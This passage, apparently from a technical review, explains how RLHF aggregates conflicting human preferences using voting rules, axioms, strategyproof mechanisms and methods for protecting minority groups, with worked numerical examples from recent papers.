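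Training is also harder. A reward model can score ten responses in ten evaluations, but a preference model needs 45 to compare every pair. The best reply also depends on the opponent, which changes during training. In the three-voter cycle, the best reply to a policy that always answers A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so a policy that keeps adjusting to its latest opponent can cycle among the three without settling. The penalty for drifting helps to damp this cycling. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability, but finds a possible limit to its stability. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which solves a series of easier games, each of which keeps the policy close to the previous solution, and reports that it works on large language models.

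The most serious objection is that majority votes don't measure how much people care. In the college example, Nash learning would favor the answer that omits the grant, as standard training does, because 80% of students prefer it. With three or more answers, Nash learning can also discard evidence of strong preferences that the Borda count uses. In Maskin's version of the five voters, the Borda count chooses B, which has the higher expected average utility, while the maximal lottery chooses A. Nash learning has the better guarantee for the worst-case population, but the Borda count may give higher average utility for a typical one.

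## Voting axioms and honest reporting

The Borda count and Nash learning both have defenders because each does well by some standards and badly by others. Social choice theorists, who study how groups make decisions, often start by writing down axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule must meet, and then look for a rule that meets them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) take this approach to reward models. They argue that fitting a model to noisy votes makes sense when there is one truth to recover, but that axioms may be a better guide when people legitimately disagree.

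Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. All five voters in the earlier example prefer B to C, so B's reward must be higher than C's.

If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow that ranking. The axiom doesn't apply when majorities form a cycle. Most of the five voters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the order must be A, B, C. Standard training puts B first, so it breaks the axiom.

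Robustness to near-duplicates concerns changes to the set of responses. If a developer has the answer "The capital of France is Paris" and adds "Paris is the capital of France", the two should get almost the same reward, and the rewards of all the other answers should barely change.

### Ranking an answer below one that everyone likes less

Standard training is Pareto optimal if the reward model can give each response any reward. When everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third response C also prefers A to C, so A has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward.

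Real reward models can't set each response's reward separately. Ge and colleagues study a simple case in which the developer freezes the language model and uses its internal description of each response, a list of numbers called features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and training chooses only the weights. Each user's utility is also a weighted sum of the same features. They proved that standard training can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency here. Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common convex loss doesn't prevent these violations.

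Suppose answers have two features, length and humour, both measured relative to a plain answer. Utility is 0.5 × length + humour for 70% of users and −length − 0.5 × humour for the other 30%. Every user compares every pair of answers and always picks the one they value more.

| Answer | Length | Humour | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.07 |
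| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.56 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The edited answer is slightly shorter and slightly funnier than the plain one, and everyone prefers it. But the best-fitting weights are 0.56 for length and 0.36 for humour, so the edited answer loses more reward for being shorter than it gains for being funnier.

The weights take these values because the two groups disagree on the other five pairs. On those pairs, the loss is lowest at moderate gaps that match a 70% vote share. The funny answer has three units of humour, so a weight of 0.36 puts it well ahead. The long answer has only one unit of length, so the weight on length must be larger to give it a suitable lead. Ranking the edited answer above the plain one would require more weight on humour than on length, which would worsen the fit on the disputed pairs by more than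 it improved the fit on the unanimous one. More votes from the same people wouldn't change this.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a reward model can get some comparisons wrong even with a single voter if the developer caps the size of the weights. Without a cap, training could keep scaling up that voter's own weights until every comparison came out right. With a cap, training prioritises the comparisons that affect the loss most. Disagreement between voters has a similar effect, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair increases the loss from voters who disagree, whichever side it favours.

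Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can fail even with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their parameters. Their counterexamples get more elaborate as flexibility increases, with 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

These theorems prove that violations are possible but don't show how common they are. The simple model assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the weights. The reversed gap in the example is also only 0.02, and large groups rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges responses against a list of rules. A violation would then mean giving the higher reward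 to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

### Rules that satisfy the axioms

Changing the data can restore Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under some further assumptions, weighted-sum rewards satisfy it if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the comparisons involving humour covered three units and those involving length about one. Balancing the data doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, though.

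Another way is to change the voting rule by fitting the reward to majority outcomes instead of individual votes, which can secure pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues proved that no rule for weighted-sum rewards can be Pareto optimal if it uses only the winner of each majority contest. Such a rule treats a unanimous vote the same as a 51% majority, so it can't guarantee that the reward will agree with the unanimous vote.

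Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining responses in order, starting with the one that wins the most majority contests. It accepts the first one for which some set of weights could produce the ranking so far without contradicting any unanimous preference. Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

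The rule satisfies both axioms. It also puts a response first if most voters rank it first, and keeps the winner in first place if a voter moves it up. In the example, it returns the ranking of the 70% (funny, long, edited, plain), which matches the other 30%'s preferences only on the one pair where everyone agrees. The rule determines only the order of the rewards. Many sets of weights give the same order with different gaps, and the trained policy depends heavily on the gaps.

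*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the step-by-step search with a single linear program that takes the unanimous and majority preferences as constraints. The simpler version of the program drops the majority constraints when there is a cycle, and can then fail to put a Condorcet winner first. A second version removes just enough majority preferences to break the cycles. The paper proves that this never removes a unanimous preference. It also proves that any solution of the second version satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency and puts a Condorcet winner first.

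### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in different words. Since a response's Borda score depends on the responses it is compared with, extra rewordings of one answer can change how the others rank.

Suppose 70% of users rank three answers A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. A has an average win rate of 70% and B has 65%, so A gets the higher reward. Now add a reworded copy of C, which users like exactly as much as C. A's average stays at 70%, but B's rises to 77% because B beats both versions of C every time, so B now gets the higher reward.

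| Answers compared | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.82 | 1.66 | 0 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 1.61 | 1.87 | 0 |

If A and B start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, adding one extra copy of the answer with the lowest reward is enough to move the policy from writing A five times as often as B to writing B 14 times as often as A.

Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe. Each response gets a weight w equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. To estimate the weights, a developer could draw random points from that space and count how many fall nearest to each response. Training then multiplies the loss for each pair by both weights:

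w(a) × w(b) × (usual loss for a against b)

and adds a small penalty for large rewards, also weighted. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, C and its copy get a sixth each. Their comparisons with A together count as much as C's did alone, and the rewards go back to those in the first row.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted method is robust to near-duplicates if similar responses have similar win rates. The guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. A measure based on wording would treat two opposite answers as near-copies if they differed only by the word "not". Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change them, however close it is.

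### Losses for other voting rules

Developers train neural networks by using the slope of a loss to adjust parameters step by step, and linear programs don't fit easily into this process. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) therefore presents losses that could replace the Bradley–Terry loss and lead to other voting rules.

One of their targets is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. For the five voters, the order A, B, C contradicts 4 of the 15 pairwise votes and B, A, C contradicts 5, so Kemeny puts A first. The corresponding loss for a single vote is

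σ(−gap / h)

where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and h controls the smoothing. As h shrinks, the loss approaches 1 for every vote that the rewards contradict and 0 for every vote they match. The table compares it with the standard loss for h = 0.5.

| Gap | Standard loss | Soft Kemeny loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
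| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The standard loss penalises contradicting a vote by a wide margin far more than contradicting it narrowly, while soft Kemeny penalises both about equally. An and colleagues proved that, as h shrinks, the rewards that minimise the soft Kemeny loss approach the Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the reward model can represent. However, the loss curve is nearly flat at a gap of −4, so training barely corrects a pair that the model has badly wrong.

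Their second loss is meant to follow the Copeland rule:

−tanh(k × (σ(gap / h) − ½)) + (λ / 2) × gap²

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, k sets how sharply it switches between the two, and the last term keeps the gaps finite. The proof that this loss leads to Copeland's rule is incomplete. It shows that the tanh term counts wins correctly for a fixed set of rewards, but it doesn't show that the rewards that minimise the loss follow the rule. When k is large and λ is tiny, each vote adds 1 to the loss if the rewards contradict it and subtracts 1 if they match it. Minimising the total therefore means contradicting as few votes as possible, which is the Kemeny rule again.

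The experiments used simulated votes on five, seven or nine options, with a separate reward for each option and no language model. Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner, except when options were nearly tied. When the votes came from a mixture of groups, soft Kemeny always put a Condorcet winner first, but the Bradley–Terry loss often didn't. These tests don't distinguish between the two new losses when there is a Condorcet winner, because the Copeland and Kemeny rules both select it.

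The Bradley–Terry loss also did badly when the simulated preferences came from a single set of utilities. This is puzzling because the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny orders should all match those utilities when comparisons are balanced. Sampling noise or incomplete training may explain part of the reported gap. An and colleagues list soft Copeland as Pareto optimal. The Copeland rule is Pareto optimal when each response can have any reward, but Ge and colleagues' theorem on majority outcomes rules out Pareto optimality for weighted-sum rewards.

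### More detailed representations

Pareto optimality failed because the reward model had too little flexibility. Dong and colleagues argue that more detail also has a drawback, since it exposes cycles that no reward can fit. On jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they measured an embedding loss, which comes from responses the model can't distinguish, and an agreement cost, which comes from win rates no single score can match. They prove that the two add up exactly to the model's excess loss over a perfect predictor of pooled win rates.

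Suppose three responses form a cycle, each beating the next two-thirds of the time, and the model's only input is one yes-or-no feature that is the same for two of them. Averaged over the responses the model can't distinguish, every win rate is 50%. Equal rewards fit these averages perfectly, so the whole excess loss of 0.057 per pair is embedding loss. If a second feature lets the model distinguish all three responses, the best rewards are still equal and the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

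Total loss stays the same in this example. With a perfect fit, adding detail can never raise it, because a more detailed model can always match a less detailed one by giving equal rewards to the responses that the simpler model doesn't distinguish. Total loss did rise with detail in Dong and colleagues' experiments, so something other than the cycles themselves, such as imperfect fitting, must have caused the increase. Their result is better read as showing that a larger reward model can learn to distinguish more responses but can't remove the agreement cost.

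Dong and colleagues also consider repeated rounds in which the developer retrains the features and the reward together, then shifts the responses towards those with high rewards. This process doesn't guarantee that either part of the loss will shrink, and it settles only when all the remaining responses have the same reward.

### How one voter can change a Borda result

All these rules treat votes as honest reports of preferences, but people who know that their votes will shape a model may misreport their preferences to influence it. Suppose three people rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. The Borda count gives an answer 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for first, second, third or fourth place.

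| Answer | Honest votes | One voter buries A | All five bury their rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **13** | 11 | 9 |
| B | 12 | **12** | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | **10** |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A wins if everyone is honest, but B wins if one of B's two supporters claims to rank the answers B, C, D, A. In pairwise comparisons, this voter only has to vote against A whenever it appears. In a large population with the same proportions, just over 10% of voters would have to do this to change the winner.

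A's supporters can respond by moving B to the bottom. If all five people rank their favorite's rival last, C wins, although they all prefer both A and B to C. The Borda count is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal only for the preferences people report.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, every rule without randomness either gives one person all the power or can sometimes be manipulated. Researchers have tried to get around this in reward models by charging people, restricting which preferences they can have, and using randomness.

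### Charging for influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets each labeller divide 100% between the possible answers. In its example, one labeller gives the first answer 60% and every other labeller gives it 20%. The developer takes the lowest percentage each answer receives and rescales these to total 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. If the first labeller claims 87% instead, the answer gets the 60% that labeller wanted.

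To prevent this, they adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer picks the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each labeller then pays for the harm they cause the others, measured as the others' total distance from the result minus the smallest total the others could have had without this labeller.

Suppose Ana gives answer A 80% and two other labellers each give it 20%. If we measure distance by squared differences, the result is the average of the three reports.

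| Ana's report | Result | Ana's distance from the result | Payment | Total cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 80% (honest) | 40% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Exaggerating brings the result closer to what Ana wants but raises her payment by more than she gains. This is because her distance from the result plus her payment equals everyone's combined distance from the result, minus an amount she can't affect. The developer already minimises the combined distance, so Ana does best by reporting her true opinion.

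But honest people with unusual opinions pay the most. Ana pays 0.08 for telling the truth, and each of the other two pays 0.02. A payment scheme meant to stop manipulation would discourage minorities from taking part. It also assumes that people can value a chatbot's answers in money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose the charges as a tax, or that companies could adjust labellers' pay. Their experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, didn't test the payments. Charging ordinary users who press a thumbs-down button seems unworkable.

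### Taking the median

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments with a method called Median-of-MLEs. It fits a separate reward to each labeller by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), the method behind the Bradley–Terry loss, and then takes the median of the fitted weights instead of their average.

Suppose five labellers' true weights on length are −2, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the last labeller reports a weight of 100, the average rises to 20.2 but the median stays at 1. Labellers above the median can move it only by reporting a weight below it, which takes the result further from what they want. If there is only one feature and each labeller wants the result to be as close as possible to their own weight, nobody gains by lying when the median is used.

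*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as approximately strategyproof. The method fits weights to noisy votes and a limited number of comparisons, so the weights only approximate what people reported.

The protection reduces accuracy, because a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the first labeller's true weight were −10, the average would be −1, and shorter answers would have the higher average utility. The median would still be 1, so the model would score longer answers higher. Fitting each person separately also requires many comparisons per person, while pooled training can use a single vote from each.

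### Picking a voter at random

A random dictatorship picks one person at random and gives that person's preferred answer. It is strategyproof because your report matters only if you are picked, and in that case honesty gets you the answer you want. When everyone prefers the same answer, the rule selects it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer doesn't need a separate model for each person to do this. In their setting, utilities are again weighted sums of fixed features, and the deployed model repeatedly chooses between two options. For each choice, they subtract the second option's features from the first's and multiply the result by p − ½, where p is the model's probability of picking the first option. They call the average over all choices the model's impact, which has one number per feature. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results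 gives that person's benefit compared with choosing by coin toss.

Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone. A model's possible impacts form a convex set, so any average of people's ideal impacts lies within it. A single model can match that average exactly or, at the edge of the set, as closely as the developer likes. For example, if 70% of people want answer A to a question and 30% want B, one model that answers A 70% of the time and B otherwise has the same impact as drawing a person at random and giving the answer they want.

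They also find that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof if people always choose the option they prefer and the deployed model faces the same mix of choices as the labellers. The Borda example differs in how the rewards are used. There, the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so falsely voting for C over A doesn't hurt B's supporter, since C had no chance of winning. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the model will later have to choose between C and A, and the false vote makes it more likely to pick C. The result therefore doesn't cover the usual final stage of RLHF, which pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest.

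A random dictatorship can be very bad for average utility. Suppose nine people value A above B by 0.1 each, and a tenth values B above A by 1. Always choosing B maximizes average utility, but the random dictatorship chooses A 90% of the time, which gives a lower average utility than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a rule can lose an arbitrarily large share of the best achievable benefit.

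They then estimated the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four datasets, because majorities with weak preferences rarely opposed a few people with very strong ones. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot dataset still ended up worse off than they would have been with random choices. This also happened under pooled training and under the policy with the highest average utility.

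### Evidence of strategic voting

The case for strategyproof training rests mostly on models of how voters might behave. Park and colleagues motivate their work with the example of people who give extreme scores on rating sites to pull the average their way, but they don't measure this behavior. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their datasets as honest and use them to estimate preferences. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem.

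The incentive to misreport depends on who is voting. A paid labeller who compares answers to strangers' questions has little to gain from misreporting and usually doesn't know how the developer will combine the votes. A ChatGPT user who picks one of two answers has almost no influence on the next model. Manipulation seems more likely where an organised group cares about the outcome, for example on political questions or on a public leaderboard that affects a company's reputation.

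A developer can't tell from votes alone how often labellers vote strategically. The person who buried A reported the ranking B, C, D, A, which is internally consistent and identical to the votes of someone who really does like A least. Asking the same question twice wouldn't expose them, because a determined strategist would give the same answer both times. The developer could test for strategic voting by telling a random half of labellers that their votes will shape a model they use, and telling the other half that the votes are only for research. If the groups voted differently, some people would be responding to the stakes, though part of the difference could also come from labellers reading more carefully when they think their votes matter.

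## Protecting minorities with one shared model

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 20% gain 3 from B and nothing from A. A has the higher average utility, 0.8 against 0.6, and most people prefer it. Without a limit on how far the policy can drift from the starting model, standard training, Nash learning and maximising average utility would therefore all lead to a policy that always gives A, and the minority would gain nothing.

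Maximizing average utility protects a minority whose preferences are strong enough. Shirali and colleagues give the example of a response that 90% of users slightly prefer to an alternative (1 against 0.5) and the other 10% find offensive (−10 against 0.5). The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, but its average utility is −0.1, lower than the alternative's 0.5. In the example of A and B, the minority cares more than the majority, but not enough to give its preferred response the higher average utility. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect such a minority too.

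### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) borrows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory and looks for the policy under which the worst-off group does best. If a policy gives A with probability p, the majority's utility is p and the minority's is 3 × (1 − p). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.75. Both groups then get 0.75, so average utility falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

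The minority gets B only a quarter of the time because it gains so much from B. If it gained 1 instead of 3, max-min would give B half the time. The sizes of the groups don't affect these shares.

Votes don't usually come with group labels, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups by expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each user to the model that makes that user's votes most probable, refits each model to its own users' votes, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, each step finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's expected reward.

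In a 2024 test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews and ignored length, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review can satisfy both groups, so this test was easier than choosing between A and B.

A larger test in the same paper used Tulu 2 7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating users from three pairs of groups. The algorithm sorted every user correctly within four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. These are the average win rates over the three pairs:

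| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, equal numbers of users | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The max-min rewards came from equal numbers of users in each group, so the second row is the fairest comparison. The last row shows how badly pooling can serve a small group, but it doesn't show whether max-min would have done better with so few votes from that group.

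Later work suggests that max-min training often doesn't protect a small minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Max-min served both groups about equally well only once the minority reached about 20%. A small group supplies few votes, so its reward model is inaccurate, and training the policy on that model doesn't help the group much.

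Their remedy is a shared layer, trained on everyone's votes, that describes each response by a few traits. Only the weights on those traits differ between groups. The experiments used film reviews and maths problems for which the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Films, max-min | Films, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
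|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, max-min would have scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on maths. Sharing helped most when the minority was small, but separate models did better on maths when the minority was 15% or 20%. The maths scores for max-min also fall before they rise, which suggests that chance played a large part. The researchers also designed their simulated groups to share a preference for short reviews and for correct answers.

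Other researchers have softened the max-min rule. *APPA* (2026) gives every group some weight at every step, because max-min uses only the worst-off group and discards what the others contribute. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the extreme case of a family of rules. A milder rule maximises the geometric mean of users' utilities, which in the example gives A 80% of the time and B 20%.

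Max-min also lets people get more of what they want by understating how much they want it. With a choice sharpness (β) of 1, minority users vote for B 95% of the time. If they deliberately voted for B only 73% of the time, their gain would look like 1 instead of 3, and they would get B twice as often. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

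### Who is worst off?

To find the worst-off group, a developer has to know how well off different people are, but adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't change their votes. Each row below therefore fits the same votes, yet the max-min policy differs:

| Where each group's zero lies | Majority's utilities for A and B | Minority's utilities for A and B | How often max-min gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
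| At its less preferred answer | 1 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 75% |
| Halfway between the answers | 0.5 and −0.5 | −1.5 and 1.5 | 50% |
| At its preferred answer | 0 and −1 | −3 and 0 | 25% |

Average utility avoids this problem because A's lead is 0.2 in every row. Shirali and colleagues' theorem implies that only weighted sums of utilities avoid it (an increasing function of a weighted sum gives the same ranking). If shifts don't matter, the ranking of two responses can depend only on how much each user's utility differs between them. The theorem rules out both max-min and the geometric mean.

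A defender of max-min can reject the premise that votes are the only evidence. Ratings could supply a zero point if people use the scale in the same way. A developer could also choose a baseline, such as the starting policy, and maximise the smallest gain over it. Adding a constant to a user's utilities doesn't change that user's gains, so this objective is well defined. The theorem doesn't cover this objective because a response's score depends on users' utilities for the baseline as well as for the response.

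The result still depends heavily on the baseline. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, any change makes one group worse off, so max-min leaves the policy unchanged. The version of max-min that compares raw outputs of separately fitted reward models is the hardest to defend, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine each model's zero point.

Estimating average utility from votes also requires such an assumption, namely that everyone has the same β. Max-min requires that assumption and a zero point. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine utilities is "inherently a social and policy question", and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. But maximizing a weighted sum doesn't divide the answers between the groups. If each minority user counted one and a half times, B would win by 0.9 to 0.8, and the policy would give B every time.

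### Giving each answer its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that avoids comparing utilities. If an answer is the favourite of 20% of people, the policy should give it about 20% of the time. Picking a voter at random and giving their favourite answer would achieve this exactly, but it requires knowing people's favourites, which can't be fully determined from win rates.

Win rates do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A in every comparison, so A's supporters can't make up a larger share of the population than A's lowest win rate. The method gives each answer in proportion to this limit:

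π(a) = lowest win rate of a / sum of the lowest win rates of all answers

In the example, if people always vote for the answer they prefer, the lowest win rates for A and B are 80% and 20%, and the policy gives the two answers in exactly those proportions. In the earlier cycle, where A, B and C were the favourites of 40%, 35% and 25% of users, the policy also matches those shares exactly, whereas the maximal lottery gave 50%, 20% and 30%.

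The output matches users' first choices less closely when there is a compromise answer. Suppose half the users rank short answers first, medium second and long last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise win rate is 50%, so each length gets a third of the output, even though half the users rank short answers first, half rank long answers first and nobody ranks medium answers first.

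The paper proves that the method satisfies four axioms:

- Moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes it less likely.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favours the preferred one.
- Every answer gets at least some fraction of its supporters' share. A developer can calculate a guaranteed fraction from the votes: it is 1 divided by the sum of the lowest win rates.
- A group with share w can't push its favourite above (1 + w) / 2 by misreporting its preferences. For a 20% minority, this limit is 60%.

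No method that uses only win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations, where M is the number of answers. With 20 answers, this limit is 10%. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, because the policy would then never give the favourite answers of people who prefer something else. A setting in the method lets the developer move gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

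The researchers tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Fully proportional training gave every film at least 49% of its supporters' share, while standard training and Nash learning left some groups with nothing. But the fully proportional method's recommendations beat a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to name a favourite colour from ten options. The worst-off group received only 9% of its share, compared with practically nothing under DPO. In a test on ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 supplied the votes. The method differed little from DPO when groups had different levels of expertise, but when they preferred different styles, the worst-off group's fraction of its share rose from 38% to 50%.

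The method assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and always votes by it. If β is 1 in the example, A wins only 59% of comparisons. Because the method cannot distinguish careless votes from a minority's votes, the policy then gives B 41% of the time, about twice its supporters' share.

### A set of rewards that splits as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models, called an ensemble. If 80% of people prefer A to B, models with about 80% of the weight should score A higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within ε if

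average of (ensemble's share for A − people's share for A)² ≤ ε

where the average covers prompts and pairs of responses.

On the order of 1/ε models are enough to keep the expected squared error below ε, however many users there are. The ensemble can consist of the rewards of k people drawn at random, weighted equally. If a share p of the population prefers A, the ensemble's estimate of p has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p) / k, which is at most 1 / (4k). With 25 models, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, which means a typical error of at most about 10 percentage points. But nobody can observe people's full rewards, and the researchers prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble from exact vote shares.

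The researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the first model favours A. The ensemble's share for A is then 100%, which is 40 points too high. The next model trains on the remaining errors, which pushes it towards B on this pair. After adding each model, they adjust every model's weight in the ensemble to fit the vote shares as closely as possible.

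The researchers trained eight models, starting from Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets, one of which used AI scores instead of human votes. Ensembles of just two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side could. That baseline is weak, because a standard reward model gives probabilities and can predict a 60:40 split on its own. The advantage of the ensemble is that each member ranks responses from a single point of view and can be used to train a separate policy. The researchers didn't train these policies, but they found that the members ranked new responses differently.

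A developer could show users answers from several policies, let users choose a policy, or draw a policy at random for each request. In the example, drawing at random gives A 80% of the time. If everyone chose the policy they preferred, average utility would be 1.40.

The members may not resemble any real group. If 20% of people are outvoted on one question and 20% on another, the votes don't show whether the two groups are the same people. A member could side with the minority on the first question and the majority on the second, even if no real person does. Halpern and colleagues aim only to reproduce the split on each question, because anonymous votes can't identify the groups behind it.

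### A guarantee for every group

Chatbot companies often know something about users from their settings and past conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use this information to train one policy that can answer members of different groups differently. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, so a user could be both over 60 and a coffee expert. Training separately for every combination of groups would leave few votes for each, since 20 groups can produce more than a million combinations.

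Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps a separate lottery over answers for each group. For each user, it blends the lotteries of all the user's groups, asks the user for one comparison, and updates those groups' lotteries and their influence on the blend. The final policy averages the blends from all rounds.

With enough votes, no fixed lottery beats this policy by much among the members of any listed group. The argument that limits Nash learning's distortion for the whole population then applies within each group. If β is 5, every group gets at least about 40% of the average utility that its own best fixed lottery would give. If a group's members share a favourite answer, the figure approaches 100%. In the example, the policy would learn to give A to the majority and B to the minority if it could tell them apart. If the developer listed a single group containing everyone, all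 users would get A.

Protecting a small group takes far more data, because the total number of votes required is inversely proportional to the group's size. With four possible answers to one prompt, six groups and a million comparisons, the theorem guarantees that no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than about 55% to 45% within a 20% group. For a 1% group, the guarantee weakens to about 73% to 27%.

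The method did much better than this in practice. On the coffee ratings, with about 3,000 comparisons, the worst-off group's best achievable average utility was 1.08 times what it received. This ratio was well below Nash learning's 1.28, but only slightly below the 1.12 from serving all four coffees equally often. On the answers about the sky, the ratio was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. The researchers also used part of the data to choose which groups to test, including some with unusual preferences.

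Brodkey and colleagues contrast their guarantee with two alternatives. One minimises the largest training loss of any group, which can leave other groups far from their own best result. The other, by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami, maximises average utility while keeping protected groups above a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.3 for the minority in the example, the policy would give A 90% of the time, and average utility would be 0.78. Setting a minimum makes the trade-off between protection and average utility explicit, but it needs a zero point, as max-min does.

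### Who decides what counts as a group

All these methods except proportional shares and calibrated ensembles depend on how someone defines the groups. If a developer puts the minority in the same group as the majority, max-min can't protect it. Separate guarantees for women and for older users don't guarantee anything for older women unless the developer lists them as a group too. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

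Inferring groups from votes avoids the need for demographic labels but can put people in the wrong group. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues sorted 60 simulated raters into three groups. The match with the true groups scored 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate reward models still narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They call two of the groups minorities, but all three had 20 members, so the test shows little about small groups. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) presents a method that learns a set of rewards without fixing the number of groups in advance.

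Developers can also collect more votes on preferences that the model captures poorly. The method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) directs human labelling towards these preferences and uses AI predictions for the rest. The method helps only if the predictions are reasonable for people whom few labellers resemble.

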